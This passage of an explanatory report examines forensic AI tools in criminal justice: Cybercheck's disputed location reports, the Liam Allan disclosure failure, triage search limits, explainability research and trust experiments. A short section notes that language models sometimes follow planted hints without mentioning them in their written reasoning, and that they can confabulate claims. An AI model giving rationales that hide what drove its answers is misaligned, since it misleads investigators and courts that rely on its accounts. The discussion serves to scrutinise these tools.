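On August 2, 2020, two men in Akron, Ohio, fired at a couple who had just parked their car, and killed a 20-month-old boy inside it. Detectives came to suspect Phillip Mendoza. They obtained warrants for location data from Sprint and Google, but neither company's data placed him or his devices on the block that night.

Two years later, police received a three-page Cybercheck report. According to the report, Mendoza's cyber profile had contacted two wireless devices near the scene after 9 pm, with an accuracy of 93.13%. Prosecutors in Summit County, which includes Akron, charged him with murder.

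Mendoza's lawyer, Donald Malarcik, noticed that the date was wrong. A police employee had apparently typed August 20 instead of August 2, so the report placed Mendoza at the scene 18 days after the shooting. Cybercheck later produced another report with the correct date, which listed the same devices, time of day and accuracy.

Global Intelligence told Wired that both reports were accurate and that it was "not uncommon" to find the same profile and device at a location on another date. Even if that were true, it would weaken the evidence, because a man's presence at an address on the night of a shooting is less suspicious if he is often there in the evening.

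Malarcik subpoenaed Mosher and hired an expert to try to review the code and both reports. Nobody could establish how the software had linked an email address to Mendoza, or his profile to the two devices. Malarcik also says that experts in a separate case saw only a couple of hundred lines of code, which searched public websites much as Google does. Mosher and the company did not answer Wired's questions about this.

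Malarcik then asked for a *Daubert* hearing on the method's reliability. Two days before the hearing, prosecutors dropped the Cybercheck evidence. Mendoza pleaded guilty in August 2024 and received a sentence of at least 15 years. His plea doesn't show that the location report was correct, since he could have been guilty even if the software had produced a false connection.

### Convictions and appeals in Summit County

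Adarus Black's lawyers did not challenge Cybercheck at his trial for the murder of an 18-year-old woman in a drive-by shooting. Mosher told the jury that the cyber profiles of Black and the driver were together at a party, then near the shooting, then back at the party. Police had given Mosher several phone numbers they linked to Black, including the number of a phone Black was carrying when they arrested him after a 19-month search. Black's half-sister testified that he didn't have a phone of his own. The phone found on Black at his arrest couldn't establish which phone, if any, he had carried on the day of the shooting.

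The jury convicted Black, and the Ohio Court of Appeals upheld the verdict. Because his lawyers had not objected at trial, he had to show that Mosher's testimony had changed the outcome. The judges assumed, without deciding, that the testimony was improper, but they pointed to other evidence, including witnesses who placed Black with the driver, recordings of the car and his flight from the state. The court did not rule on whether Cybercheck works. In another case in which the defence did not challenge the tool, a jury convicted Salah Mahdi over a shooting at a barbershop. The Ohio Court of Appeals affirmed his conviction in *State v. Mahdi* (2023).

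Brad Gessner, chief counsel to the county prosecutor, defended the office's use of the reports by saying that detectives had found some of the same things in the cases that went to trial. But such agreement supports the reports only if the software reached its result independently. Investigators supplied the case details, and nobody outside the company could check how much the result depended on those details.

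Other defendants asked to see the software, as the defence had in the disputes over DNA programs. Javion Rankin's lawyers asked for the sources and programs used to place him near a murder, and the data behind the accuracy figures. The trial judge ordered prosecutors to provide all of this. They said they could not obtain the algorithms, and the judge excluded the Cybercheck report.

The judge had also tried to reproduce the results using Google and included images from that search in the exclusion order. In *State v. Rankin* (2024), the Ohio Court of Appeals reversed the exclusion because a trial judge may not investigate the facts independently. It sent the case back without deciding whether the report was reliable.

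A week earlier the same court had reversed a similar order in the case of two brothers, Demonte and Demetrius Carr. Their trial judge had given prosecutors 48 hours to produce the software. In *State v. Carr* (2024), the Ohio Court of Appeals said the judge should have considered a less severe remedy, such as postponing the trial to allow time to subpoena the company. The defence had waited until two weeks before trial to ask for a court order and had not requested a *Daubert* hearing. Mosher testified that in another case he had offered to spend days showing defence experts how the system worked, but that he would not send them the material even under a protective order.

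Ohio's rules require prosecutors to disclose only what they possess or can reasonably obtain. The court left open whether that includes the data and software of a company whose product is designed solely for law enforcement. If it doesn't, police can base a case on a private company's conclusion, and prosecutors don't have to disclose the data and software behind it.

By contrast, a New York judge did consider reliability and barred Cybercheck evidence in 2023 after finding that prosecutors had not shown it to be reliable or well accepted.

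### The printer in Midland County

In November 2021, passers-by in Midland County, Texas, found the burning body of Saffire Armenta in a field. Sheriff's deputies suspected her former boyfriend, Sergio Cerna, who had sent her threatening text messages, but they had no evidence placing him near the scene. They asked Cybercheck for help. Its report gave an accuracy of 97.25% and stated that Cerna's cyber profile had contacted a wireless LaserJet printer near the field on the day she was found.

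Cerna's lawyers requested a *Daubert* hearing, which began in January 2024. It was the only one Cybercheck had faced, according to Wired. Halfway through, before the defence could cross-examine Mosher, the prosecutor Lisa Borden withdrew his testimony and the report. Borden later explained that the prosecution would have needed to authenticate the data, and by then nobody could find the printer.

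The jury convicted Cerna without the report. According to the Odessa American, jurors heard about messages in which he threatened to find Armenta and burn her, and they sentenced him to life in prison. His lawyer said he would appeal.

### Whether an investigator could find the same data

Mosher responded to demands for the software by saying nobody needed it. He testified at Black's trial that a skilled investigator given the report would "come up with the exact same results" because the information came from open sources.

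This argument has some merit. Suppose a report said that Smith, the suspect in the shoe example, had posted a photograph of the burgled kitchen at 11 pm, and it gave the web address. An expert could check this by opening the page, without knowing which algorithm had found it. But that check is possible only if the report identifies the source and either the page still exists or someone has saved a copy. Mosher has testified that Cybercheck did not record where it got its data or how it connected one item to another.

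Wired asked Rob Lee to review the reports and Mosher's testimony. Lee is chief of research at the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation where Mosher had taken courses. He and a team of researchers concluded that some of the information was highly unlikely to have come from public sources. To learn when a phone contacted a wireless network, an analyst has to intercept the signal or obtain records from the phone or the network. These records aren't public, and police need a warrant for them.

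Lee's team did not examine the software, so it could not rule out a source the company had kept secret. However, a secret source would also defeat Mosher's argument, because an outside investigator could not consult it.

The company replied that the police work with analysts who manually replicate its findings, and that prosecutions go ahead only on evidence that agencies have gathered and verified. It did not address Lee's point about connection records. In the cases Wired and NBC News describe, attempts to check the findings mostly failed.

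| Information from Cybercheck | Attempt to check it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An email account belonged to a suspect in Ohio | State investigators served a warrant on the email provider | The provider said the account had never existed |
| A suspect's profile had contacted a router at a house in Aurora, Colorado | Detectives asked the resident of more than 20 years | The resident had never had a router by that name |
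| Two men accused of a fatal robbery in Akron had certain social media accounts | Defence experts searched for the accounts | They could not find them |
| A missing girl and her mother were in Oregon | Police learned where the two had lived after finding them elsewhere | The pair had lived in Oregon |

These are cases that came to reporters' attention, so they can't provide an error rate, but they contradict the claim that any competent investigator would get the same results.

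### The accuracy figures

The Akron robbery report gave a figure of 98.2%, higher than Cerna's. Mosher has said that Cybercheck is generally more than 90% accurate, but he has not explained exactly how it calculates the percentages. Contradictory information, for example about who owned an email address, supposedly lowered the score. The system then discarded that information, although it could have been the most useful to the defence.

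A court would need to know how often Cybercheck places people at scenes where they were not. The likelihood ratio for a report is:

LR = P(report places him there | he was there) / P(report places him there | he was not)

If the software correctly places 93% of guilty suspects at the scene and wrongly places 1% of innocent ones there, the ratio is 93. If it also places 93% of innocent suspects there, the ratio is 1 and the report is worthless. The mistyped date in Mendoza's case was an accidental test of how often the software wrongly places people at a scene. Police had no reason to think he was there on August 20, but the software put him there anyway. He might really have been there, and a single result can't establish a rate, but this result should have prompted a proper test.

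Mosher also testified that in about 2,900 location searches since January 2021, only one person had turned out not to be at the location Cybercheck gave, which would be an accuracy of 99.97%. If the accuracy percentages in the reports, between 93% and 98%, meant what they appear to mean, there would have been roughly 60 to 200 errors. About 1,900 of the searches were for past locations, which are often in dispute, and it is unclear how anyone confirmed them.

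The decimal places are another reason for doubt. Justifying the last digit of 93.13% would take nearly 100 million searches with known answers. The figure is more likely a score from a formula than a measured error rate.

### Allegations about Mosher's testimony

Defence lawyers have accused Mosher of lying under oath about his experience. In a Colorado case about child sexual abuse images, he said he had testified as an expert in two Canadian cases. According to a defence filing quoted by NBC News, Canadian officials later said he had not testified in one and that the supposed defendant in the other had never been charged. Colorado prosecutors moved to dismiss their case in August 2023, without giving a reason in the motion.

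NBC News also found conflicting testimony about peer review. According to the defence filing, Mosher said at one hearing that nobody had peer-reviewed the software. According to a judge's ruling in another case, he later said that the University of Saskatchewan had. When that judge ordered him to produce the study, he supplied a 47-page document that appears to be a set of instructions. The university told NBC News that it had a research contract with the company but did not create the document, and that the research had not been peer-reviewed.

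Mosher did not respond to either news organisation's questions about the allegations. Global Intelligence said he had felt obliged to mention any involvement in a court case, including providing statements. A Summit County prosecutor called the matter "more of a lost-in-translation issue". The county sheriff's office confirmed in 2024 that it was investigating whether Mosher had lied under oath.

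### An arrest in New York

New York State Police arrested Edward Holley in 2023 for the 2003 murder of his former girlfriend, Megan McDonald, and cited Cybercheck in the criminal complaint. Gomez (2024) obtained messages showing that a police investigator and Mosher knew local prosecutors had concerns about the evidence (*News 12 uncovers ‘questionable’ AI evidence used by state police*). The special prosecutor who took over the case said in June 2024 that she had "not relied" on the evidence.

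The Cybercheck evidence never reached a jury. *Edward Holley speaks out after acquittal in Megan McDonald murder retrial* (Gomez, 2026) reports that it was "ultimately deemed unreliable". Holley's first trial ended without a verdict in April 2025, according to Cybergenetics' *New York v Edward Holley*, and a second jury acquitted him on March 18, 2026. He had been in jail since his indictment in January 2024.

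Prosecutors had relied partly on a TrueAllele result from McDonald's phone, with a likelihood ratio of only 53. Nandy (2026) reports in *Not guilty verdict* that the jury's foreperson called the DNA evidence weak, though some jurors thought Holley may have killed her. The acquittal doesn't prove his innocence, and police had suspected him long before they used Cybercheck. Still, police cited a location report to support a murder charge when they knew prosecutors doubted it.

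### Source data, method and error rates

Police could have measured Cybercheck's error rate without seeing any code. A department could have asked the company where 20 of the department's officers had been at particular times, and included some false locations to see whether the software confirmed them. The company regularly offered to run cases for free, but Wired found little sign that agencies had sought evidence for the company's claims before using the software. Ohio's Bureau of Criminal Investigation told Summit County prosecutors that the technology made sense. The bureau later signed a $30,000 trial contract but decided not to renew it, because some leads hadn't worked out and many cases had produced no results.

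A description of the method would have helped experts judge whether the claims were technically possible, but they still could not have checked the report on Mendoza because the inputs no longer existed. In the California DNA case, people could rerun STRmix at different thresholds because they still had the instrument's data.

The most serious gap for defendants was therefore that the company had not preserved its source data. Mosher said it would be impossible to keep everything the software searched because it amounted to zettabytes (a zettabyte is about a trillion gigabytes). But the company only needed to save the items that linked a person to an email address and a device to a place, along with anything that contradicted those links. A defence expert could have used these records to check the links without the source code.

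Police needed those records too, even when Cybercheck was right. The girl in the table was nine when she disappeared from Illinois in 2017, and police suspected her mother of abducting her. A sergeant received the report placing them in Oregon but couldn't use it to get a search warrant, because it came with no supporting evidence. In 2023, a shop worker in North Carolina recognised the mother from a television programme. The sergeant then learned that the two had been living in Oregon until several months earlier.

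## AI searches of seized phones and computers

Police who seize a phone usually hold a copy of its contents that is far too large to read. In an English rape case that collapsed in 2017, messages that undermined the prosecution had been in a police download since early 2016. AI tools can now sort such downloads quickly, but an officer who relies on these tools may never see the material they rank low.

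### The download in the Liam Allan case

In January 2016 a woman told the Metropolitan Police, London's main police force, that Liam Allan had raped and sexually assaulted her on several occasions. Allan said the relationship had been consensual. The officer in charge of the case sent her phone to the force's digital laboratory to recover deleted messages. He searched the download and noted in February that it held nothing relevant, but he did not record how he had searched it. The Metropolitan Police Service and CPS (2018), in *A joint review of the disclosure process*, later reconstructed what happened. (The CPS, or Crown Prosecution Service, brings most prosecutions in England and Wales.)

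English police must follow reasonable lines of enquiry, whether they point towards or away from a suspect. Prosecutors must give the defence anything that could reasonably undermine the prosecution case or help the accused.

Several people had a chance to catch the officer's mistake. The prosecutor who approved the charges in February 2017 did not ask about the download, even though a police report mentioned it. The officer then left the download off the list of unused material that police prepare for prosecutors. In June, Allan's lawyers asked for the woman's social media messages about the relationship, and the officer told the prosecutor that a wider check was not "proportionate or necessary". When the prosecution's barrister asked in November whether anyone had looked at the download, the officer said there was nothing relevant in it.

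The trial began on November 27, 2017, with a new prosecution barrister, who gave the defence a copy of the download the next day. Allan's barrister had found the messages by the time the judge discharged the jury on November 30. Prosecutors dropped the case on December 14. According to ITV's *'Urgent' police review after rape trial collapses* (2017), Allan had faced 12 counts, and the judge said there could have been a serious miscarriage of justice without the messages.

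ITV reported 40,000 undisclosed messages. The police and prosecutors counted more than 57,000 lines of message data in the download, but a line may not be exactly one message. ITV also reported that police revealed the messages the day before the trial, but the official chronology dates the handover to the second day of the trial.

Reading 57,000 lines at five seconds each would take 79 hours, or about two working weeks. The officer blamed the number of downloads he handled and wrote, "I had wrongly assured myself that I had looked through this entire download." The Metropolitan Police Service and CPS found no evidence that anyone had deliberately withheld material, and attributed the failure to "a combination of error, lack of challenge, and lack of knowledge". Allan told reporters that the prosecution's evidence "appeared to be cherry picked", according to The Justice Gap, a magazine about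 law. Nothing in the official account suggests that the officer used AI.

### False hits and missed items

A search can show an officer something irrelevant, which is a false hit, or fail to show something relevant, which is a missed item. Suppose that 60 of the messages on a phone matter to a case. A tool picks out 300 messages, including 45 of the 60. Two standard measures describe how well it did:

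precision = relevant items shown / all items shown = 45 / 300 = 15%

recall = relevant items shown / all relevant items = 45 / 60 = 75%

The officer has to read and dismiss 255 false hits. This is tedious, but the officer can check each message against the rest of the conversation and work out the tool's precision. A false hit becomes dangerous if someone mistakes a joke about a robbery for a confession. Even then, the defence will see the message and can point out that it was a joke.

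Nobody sees the 15 messages the tool missed. The officer can't calculate the tool's recall, because in a real case nobody knows that the total is 60. Explaining each hit wouldn't help, since people wouldn't know about the missed messages and so wouldn't ask why the tool rejected them.

### How a triage tool sorts files

Triage means deciding what to look at first. Researchers have used AI to rank devices and files by likely relevance, importance or unusual activity, according to *Data triage in digital forensics*. Some tools classify files. For example, developers train a model on labelled pictures to estimate how likely a new picture is to show a weapon, and the tool then sorts every picture on the phone into categories. The paper proposes classifying images and videos by features defined by experts, so that investigators can search for a particular one. When such a feature is the reason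 for a classification, an investigator can often check it by looking at the picture.

Other tools rank files. Suppose police seize the phone of Smith, the suspect in the shoe example, and an officer asks for messages about burglary and stolen goods. The tool turns the request and each message into a list of numbers, much as a face recognition program does with faces. It scores each message by how close its list is to the request's and shows the officer every message that scores 0.50 or more. The messages and scores below are invented.

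| Message | Score | Shown to the officer |
|---|---|---|
| "Know anyone who'd buy a laptop, no questions?" | 0.86 | Yes |
| "I stole your charger, sorry" | 0.71 | Yes |
| "Last bus cancelled, staying at mum's" | 0.08 | No |

The message about the charger is a false hit. The one about the bus, which Smith sent on the night of the burglary, may be his alibi. Its low score was correct, because the message is not about burglary or stolen goods. A cut-off of 0.05 would have returned it, along with much else on the phone. To find it efficiently, the officer needed to run a different search, such as one for messages about where Smith was that night. In Allan's case, searching the phone for descriptions of an assault could likewise have missed messages about the rest of the relationship.

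### The case for explainable digital forensics

Solanke (2022) argues in *Explainable digital forensics AI* that an explanation matters as much as the model when the result may end up in court. Solanke focuses mainly on neural networks but also counts random forests, like the one the Netherlands Forensic Institute uses, as closed boxes.

Solanke gives examples of models reaching conclusions for bad reasons. According to one report, a surveillance system trained on footage of crimes learned to treat three handshakes in a row as a likely drug deal. In an experiment, a model classified an example correctly with 57% confidence, then misclassified it with 99% confidence after researchers made a change too small to notice. A defence lawyer who showed this to a jury could cast doubt on every result from a similar model.

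Solanke also criticises developers for mostly explaining results that the model got right. This matters particularly in triage, because a tool that explains only its hits gives no reasons for what it left out. Solanke wants contrastive explanations, which account for why a model chose one category over another. For the message about the bus, a contrastive explanation might be that it would have ranked highly if the officer had asked about Smith's movements, but someone would have to find the message before asking for the explanation.

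The paper mainly offers recommendations, and its stated aim is to reduce distrust of AI in digital forensics. But some distrust is useful, because an officer who trusted the burglary search more would have been even less likely to run a second one.

In *XAI-CF*, Alam and Altiparmak (2026) propose a framework for building explanations into every phase of an investigation of digital devices. They review 69 articles published between 2016 and 2025 and discuss obstacles such as bias and oversimplified explanations. A literature review can't measure how many relevant files a tool misses or whether an explanation helps an examiner find them. Measuring either would require experiments on devices whose contents the researchers already knew.

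Alam and Altiparmak include the accused among the people with an interest in how an AI system works, but mainly because that knowledge could help someone evade it. Evasion is a reasonable concern when publishing a tool's weaknesses, but it is a poor reason to withhold an account of how the tool searched a particular phone, because police have already copied the phone and the suspect can no longer change the copy.

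### SHAP and network evidence

Investigators of computer break-ins examine records of the traffic between machines. Vela and Pellicer (2026), in *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, built a program that sorts this traffic into normal activity and types of attack, and used SHAP to see which features drove its answers. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

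F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect model scores 1. Vela and Pellicer averaged the score across categories, so that a model couldn't do well just by recognising the most common one.

An early model scored 0.984 using only network addresses, port numbers and times. SHAP showed that it relied most on the time of each event. The dataset combined separate recording sessions, one for each type of attack, so the model had learned to recognise the session. Without the times, its score fell to 0.662. In this case, a post-hoc explanation exposed an error that the test score had not revealed.

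Another model scored 0.9992 in testing using 78 features. A typical alert from a real security system contains values for only four of those features, and the program set the others to zero, so the model classified a real password-guessing attack as normal traffic. A simpler model with five features scored 0.9655 in testing but caught the attack.

Vela and Pellicer then recorded traffic from their own computer, and the program labelled all 111 events malicious. SHAP helped them trace this to several faults, including a training procedure that had not used the labels for types of attack. One model with that fault had scored 0.9932 in testing. A corrected model classified about 87% of the events as normal, but scored only 0.6214 on the harder task of distinguishing 18 categories. It is unclear whether the remaining events were malicious, because Vela and Pellicer first describe the traffic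 as legitimate but later say the corrected model found a machine in it that was scanning the network.

SHAP was useful here because the developers using it could investigate a suspicious reason, retrain the model and test it again. Even so, they found the last two problems through real traffic rather than SHAP. An officer with the SHAP values for a single alert would have had little chance of discovering the faulty training procedure. No lawyers have evaluated the program, and nobody has tested it in a court case.

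In an earlier paper, *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Vela and Pellicer, 2026), the same researchers trained models on artificial traffic and tested them on real traffic. On one dataset the score was 0.96. On another, the model found every attack, but almost four in five of its alarms were false. On a third, it missed about 80% of the attacks. The researchers also warn that SHAP values can't prove malicious intent.

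### Language models and linked sources

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, let an investigator ask about a phone's contents in ordinary words. The software usually searches the downloaded data for passages that resemble the question and passes them to the model, which writes an answer. The search ranks passages in a similar way to the ranking in the table, so it can miss the same messages. Practitioners were trying out such features by December 2026. Forensic Focus' *DFIR News, 07 Dec 2026* (2026), a bulletin for digital investigators, lists a test of AI chat features on a forensic image, a complete copy of a device's storage.

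The bulletin also summarises a warning that language models can corrupt the record of an investigation without leaving a trace. A vendor may update the model, so that the same question gets a different answer a month later. The software may cut off text that is too long for the model to process at once. The model may also confabulate, producing claims that appear in none of the files. These failures would be harder to notice than a program crashing on a damaged file, because the answer would still read well. AI agents that can act on a live computer might also destroy the contents of its working memory before anyone copies them. The bulletin gives no figures for how often any of this happens.

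Suppose an officer asks an AI tool where Smith was on the night of the burglary. The tool answers that he was probably at his mother's house and links to message 41,207, which he sent at 11:04 pm. The officer can open the message, read what came before it and ask his mother. Being able to trace an answer to its source in this way is called traceability, and it doesn't require anyone to understand how the model found the message. It would also help the officer catch a confabulated answer, because the linked message wouldn't support it.

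Another tool writes a rationale for its answer. According to the rationale, the tool reviewed all the messages, gave most weight to those from the relevant evening and found no sign that Smith was at home. The officer can't check any of this by opening a file. The model produces the rationale the same way it produces the answer, by generating likely text, and the software may have passed it only 200 of the messages.

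A model's written reasoning can also omit what drove its answer. When researchers planted hints in questions, models sometimes followed a hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. This gives investigators good reason not to treat a clear rationale as a record of what the model did. The experiments tested general-purpose models, though, so they don't show how often a forensic tool's rationale would be incomplete.

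Links to sources let an officer check what is in an answer, but an answer with ten accurate links can still leave out an eleventh message that contradicts it.

### Magnet's comparison with human examiners

Magnet Forensics makes software that police use to extract and analyse data from phones and computers. In October 2026 it launched a research lab to publish peer-reviewed studies of AI in digital forensics, according to its press release in Forensic Focus, *Magnet Forensics Launches Magnet AI Research Lab To Provide Peer-Backed Evidence* (2026). The company presented a paper in the *Journal of Forensic Sciences* as the lab's first study.

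Magnet Forensics' *Making media authentication easier to understand with automated analysis* describes a study of video authentication rather than phone searches. An examiner checking a video may run dozens of technical tests on its metadata, file structure and encoding. The company's product Magnet Verify includes an AI system that interprets the results and gives a simple conclusion. The researchers assembled 14 video files of known origin, including camera originals, edited files, social media clips, AI-generated videos and files meant to be difficult to classify. Twenty trained examiners judged each file, and the researchers compared the examiners' opinions and the system's conclusions with the files' actual origins.

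Magnet Forensics' *Evaluating the use of a novel expert system* reports that the system performed "22% better than a human", which could mean 22 percentage points higher or 22% higher in relative terms. If the examiners were right 70% of the time, for example, the system would be right 92% of the time on the first reading and about 85% on the second.

The test was also small. The examiners made 280 judgments between them, but the system made only 14, so each file accounted for about seven percentage points of its score. A tool that is right 85% of the time would get all 14 right in about one test out of ten.

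Magnet sells the system, and its own team ran the study. The stated purpose was to show that the outputs were reliable and to build confidence in the technology. Peer review offers some protection, and testing against known answers was the right approach. An independent laboratory should still repeat the comparison with many more files, preferably ones that Magnet did not help choose.

Bollé, in *Evaluating Results from Automated Systems in Forensic Science*, recommends testing whether a system suits both the question and the data. By that standard, Magnet's result can't support claims about AI searches of phones. To support such claims, testers would need phones on which they had planted or already identified every relevant message, so they could count how many the tool missed.

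### Recording what the tool left out

When police search a large download, the method and search words should be recorded, and the prosecution and defence should be told about them, according to the Metropolitan Police Service and CPS. For a keyword search, this may be enough for the defence to repeat it. An AI search depends on much more than the words an officer types, so the tool would have to save:

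1. A hash of the full download, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, and a list of files the tool couldn't read, such as encrypted chats or voice notes.
2. Every question the officer asked, with the time, the version of the model and its settings.
3. The score or category of every item, including those the tool did not show, and the cut-off it used.
4. For a language model, the passages it received and any text that the software cut.
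5. Which items a person opened.

With this record, Smith's lawyer could see that the officer had asked only about burglary and stolen goods. The lawyer could then look up the messages from that night and find the one about the bus, which scored 0.08. Storing an identifier and a score for each of 57,000 lines would take roughly three megabytes, about as much as one photograph.

The defence also needs to know that nobody has edited the record or replaced the model. In their network program, Vela and Pellicer keep a fixed copy of the model and use hashes to link the record of each step to the previous one, so a change to one entry shows in all the later ones. The hashes show whether someone has altered the record, but not who did it.

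Reading a random sample of the unread items would give some idea of how much the tool missed, but it could easily overlook a few crucial messages. In the earlier example, 15 relevant messages remained among the 56,700 the tool did not show. An officer who read 1,500 of those at random would have about a one-in-three chance of finding any of the 15. If the officer found none, the rest could still plausibly include more than 100 relevant messages.

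The defence could search the whole download, as Allan's barrister eventually did, but the phone often belongs to a complainant or witness and may contain years of private conversations unrelated to the case. One compromise would be for the defence to write questions for the laboratory to run on the full download. The defence would receive the relevant results and a record of the search, without access to everything else. Allan's lawyers had in effect supplied such a question five months before the trial, when they asked for messages about the relationship.

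## Experiments on whether explanations change trust and decisions

People who receive an explanation may trust a tool more without getting any better at noticing its mistakes. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's evaluation included seven DNA experts, too few to settle whether this happens. Researchers have run larger experiments with police officers, fingerprint examiners, mock jurors and members of the public, but many measured trust without checking whether it was justified.

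### Trust and calibrated reliance

Trust is a belief that a tool will perform well, while reliance is what someone does with its advice. Calibrated reliance means following the tool when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. In a hypothetical test, a face-matching tool gives an examiner 100 opinions, 80 right and 20 wrong. The examiner judges them without explanations, then a similar batch with explanations.

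| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 60 | 76 |
| Right advice rejected | 20 | 4 |
| Wrong advice followed | 8 | 18 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 12 | 2 |

With explanations, the examiner follows 94 of the tool's opinions instead of 68, and a questionnaire would probably show more trust. Correct decisions also rise, from 72 to 78, but the examiner catches only 2 of the tool's 20 errors instead of 12. If every wrong opinion names an innocent person, the explanations put ten more innocent people at risk. Researchers will not see this harm if they measure only trust or only overall accuracy.

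Psychologists describe two biases that can distort how much people rely on a tool. Automation bias is the tendency to give a computer's output too much weight and neglect other evidence. An examiner with this bias might accept a face match even though only one of the two faces has a scar. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already thinks. A detective with this bias accepts the match because he already suspected the man, and would have questioned a match to anyone else. An explanation that makes the examiner doubt the tool may not help the detective, who needs a reason to question his suspicion of the man.

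### Police officers and predicted escape routes

*‘Just like I thought’* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested both biases on 124 Dutch police officers. In an online survey, the officers read descriptions of a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing, and had to help seal off the area. For each crime, they saw a map with two locations, and a mock AI system recommended one of them. The researchers had interviewed officers beforehand to learn which location most would favour. For the robbery, most favoured the one near the motorway, because robbers of cash machines usually escape in fast cars. The system recommended either the favoured location or the other one at random, with or without a short reason.

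The officers rated their trust in the advice from 1 to 7 and chose a location. They completed 294 scenarios between them, with these average ratings:

| Advice | No reason given | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Matched officers' usual judgment | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Went against it | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Officers trusted advice significantly more when it matched their professional judgment (p = 0.003). Explanations had no statistically significant effect (p = 0.328). Officers who trusted the advice more were also more likely to follow it, though this link was barely significant (p = 0.045). Selten and colleagues conclude that officers are prone to confirmation bias rather than automation bias. They add that a larger sample might reveal a small effect of explanations. The rise from 4.73 to 4.98 may reflect such an effect.

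The evidence that this is a bias is weaker than the evidence that officers don't follow AI blindly. It can be reasonable to trust advice more when it agrees with you. If an officer and a tool each pick the right one of two locations 70% of the time, and make their mistakes independently, they will be right about 84% of the times they agree. The study measured trust and choices but not whether the choices were correct, so it can't show whether the officers' greater trust in advice they agreed with was reasonable or biased.

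The reasons also gave officers little new information. The system justified the motorway location on the grounds that robbers often flee that way, which the researchers had learned from officers. New evidence, such as a camera sighting of the car heading north, might have changed more minds.

The participants were mostly serving officers working on a realistic task, so the results probably transfer fairly well to quick decisions on patrol. A detective considering an arrest has more time and can check the advice against other evidence. But detectives often turn to a tool after settling on a suspect, as in Akron, where police already suspected Phillip Mendoza when Cybercheck placed him near the shooting. The officers in this experiment questioned advice least when it confirmed a suspicion.

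### Retired officers and lay users

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime is likely, to help police decide where to patrol. Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, gave a mock version to 12 retired Dutch officers and 180 people with no police experience. In each of eight rounds, participants read some investigation notes and picked a hotspot on a map. An AI assistant then picked one too, and participants could keep or change their choice. Some saw no explanation of the AI's pick, and others saw a written one, a visual one or both. The written version gave a confidence score, the main factors with percentages, and a similar past case.

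The retired officers who saw text and visuals together reported more trust, averaging about 61 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 41 for the other groups. With only 12 officers across four groups, one officer's high rating could account for much of that gap. None of the explanations made officers or lay users better at following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Lay users found the visual and combined explanations more useful than no explanation, but did not trust the assistant more because of them.

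On average, the officers ended up with the correct hotspot in four of the eight rounds and the lay users in three. The assistant was right in four, so anyone who always followed it would have done as well as the officers and better than the lay users. Twelve of the lay users said they accepted the assistant's answer when an explanation was hard to follow.

The experiment may have underestimated how much explanations can help. Nobody can know which hotspot is correct, so Mehrotra and colleagues assigned right and wrong answers to balance the design. An explanation can only help someone catch an error if it contains some sign of the error, and it is unclear whether these explanations did. By contrast, when the NFI's picture showed that two fewer alleles would have changed the prediction, an analyst had two peaks to recheck.

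### Citizens who received any reason at all

Two larger Dutch experiments with members of the public had a different result. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025) describes tests of a mock version of a system that the Dutch police use to give people recommendations online. The first experiment, with 717 people, compared an account of the procedure, a rationale for the recommendation, and both together. Every version raised trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. The second experiment, with 1,005 people, added specific instructions on how to get the outcome the person wanted. From both experiments, the researchers concluded that explanations in any form strengthen trust. They suggest that people may respond to the government's effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains.

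Several things could explain why the results differed from those for the police officers. The citizen samples were much larger, so the studies could detect smaller effects. Officers could weigh the advice against their professional knowledge, whereas most citizens probably knew nothing about how the police system worked. The tasks were also different.

Extra trust may be a good result for a police website, provided the recommendations are sound. In a courtroom it would be a bad result, because if people respond to the effort to explain rather than the content, a vendor could win their trust with an explanation that contains almost no information. Neither experiment shows that this would happen with jurors, who hear cross-examination and have to consider someone's liberty, but jurors, like the citizens, have little expertise of their own.

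### Examiners, rankings and case details

Forensic examiners have long worked with a simpler kind of machine advice. An automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS) searches a database for prints that resemble one from a crime scene and lists them with the most similar first. In *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) gave 23 fingerprint examiners a total of 3,680 such lists as part of their normal casework. Each list had 15 prints, which made 55,200 comparisons. They had changed the position of the matching print, so the order no longer reflected the system's similarity ranking.

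Examiners were more likely to make false identifications at the top of the candidate list, even when the correct match was further down. The position of the matching print also affected how often they wrongly excluded it or called it inconclusive. This is some of the best evidence on automation bias in forensic work, because the participants were professionals doing their usual job. In everyday use the top candidate is often the right one, so it makes sense to pay it extra attention, but examiners may also lower their standard for declaring a match.

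A face search produces a similar list, often with scores and personal details attached. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) asked 149 American adults to act as examiners. In each of two tasks, participants compared a picture of a real suspect with three presumably innocent candidates. One task randomly assigned each candidate a score of 98, 90 or 84, and the other a piece of biographical information. The table shows the average similarity rating, on a scale from 1 to 7, and the choices of participants who picked a candidate.

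| Detail beside the face | Similarity rating | Share of picks |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Convicted of similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time of the crime | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Served in the Coast Guard | 3.14 | 22.6% |

Stewart and Kukucka found that a high score made a face look more like the suspect but did not make people more likely to accuse that person, whereas a criminal record did. They present both results as evidence of bias that impedes identification, but the scores changed only how similar the faces seemed. The two tasks can't show that biographical details matter more than scores, because one used Black faces and the other used White faces.

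About 22 people identified the man who was in prison at the time of the crime. Many of them may not have read his details closely, since only 21 of the 149 participants made fewer than two mistakes on a six-item attention check. Real examiners would presumably take more care, but their lists can contain hundreds of candidates, including faces far more alike than these. The experiment also never included the true culprit, so it can't show whether scores help people find him.

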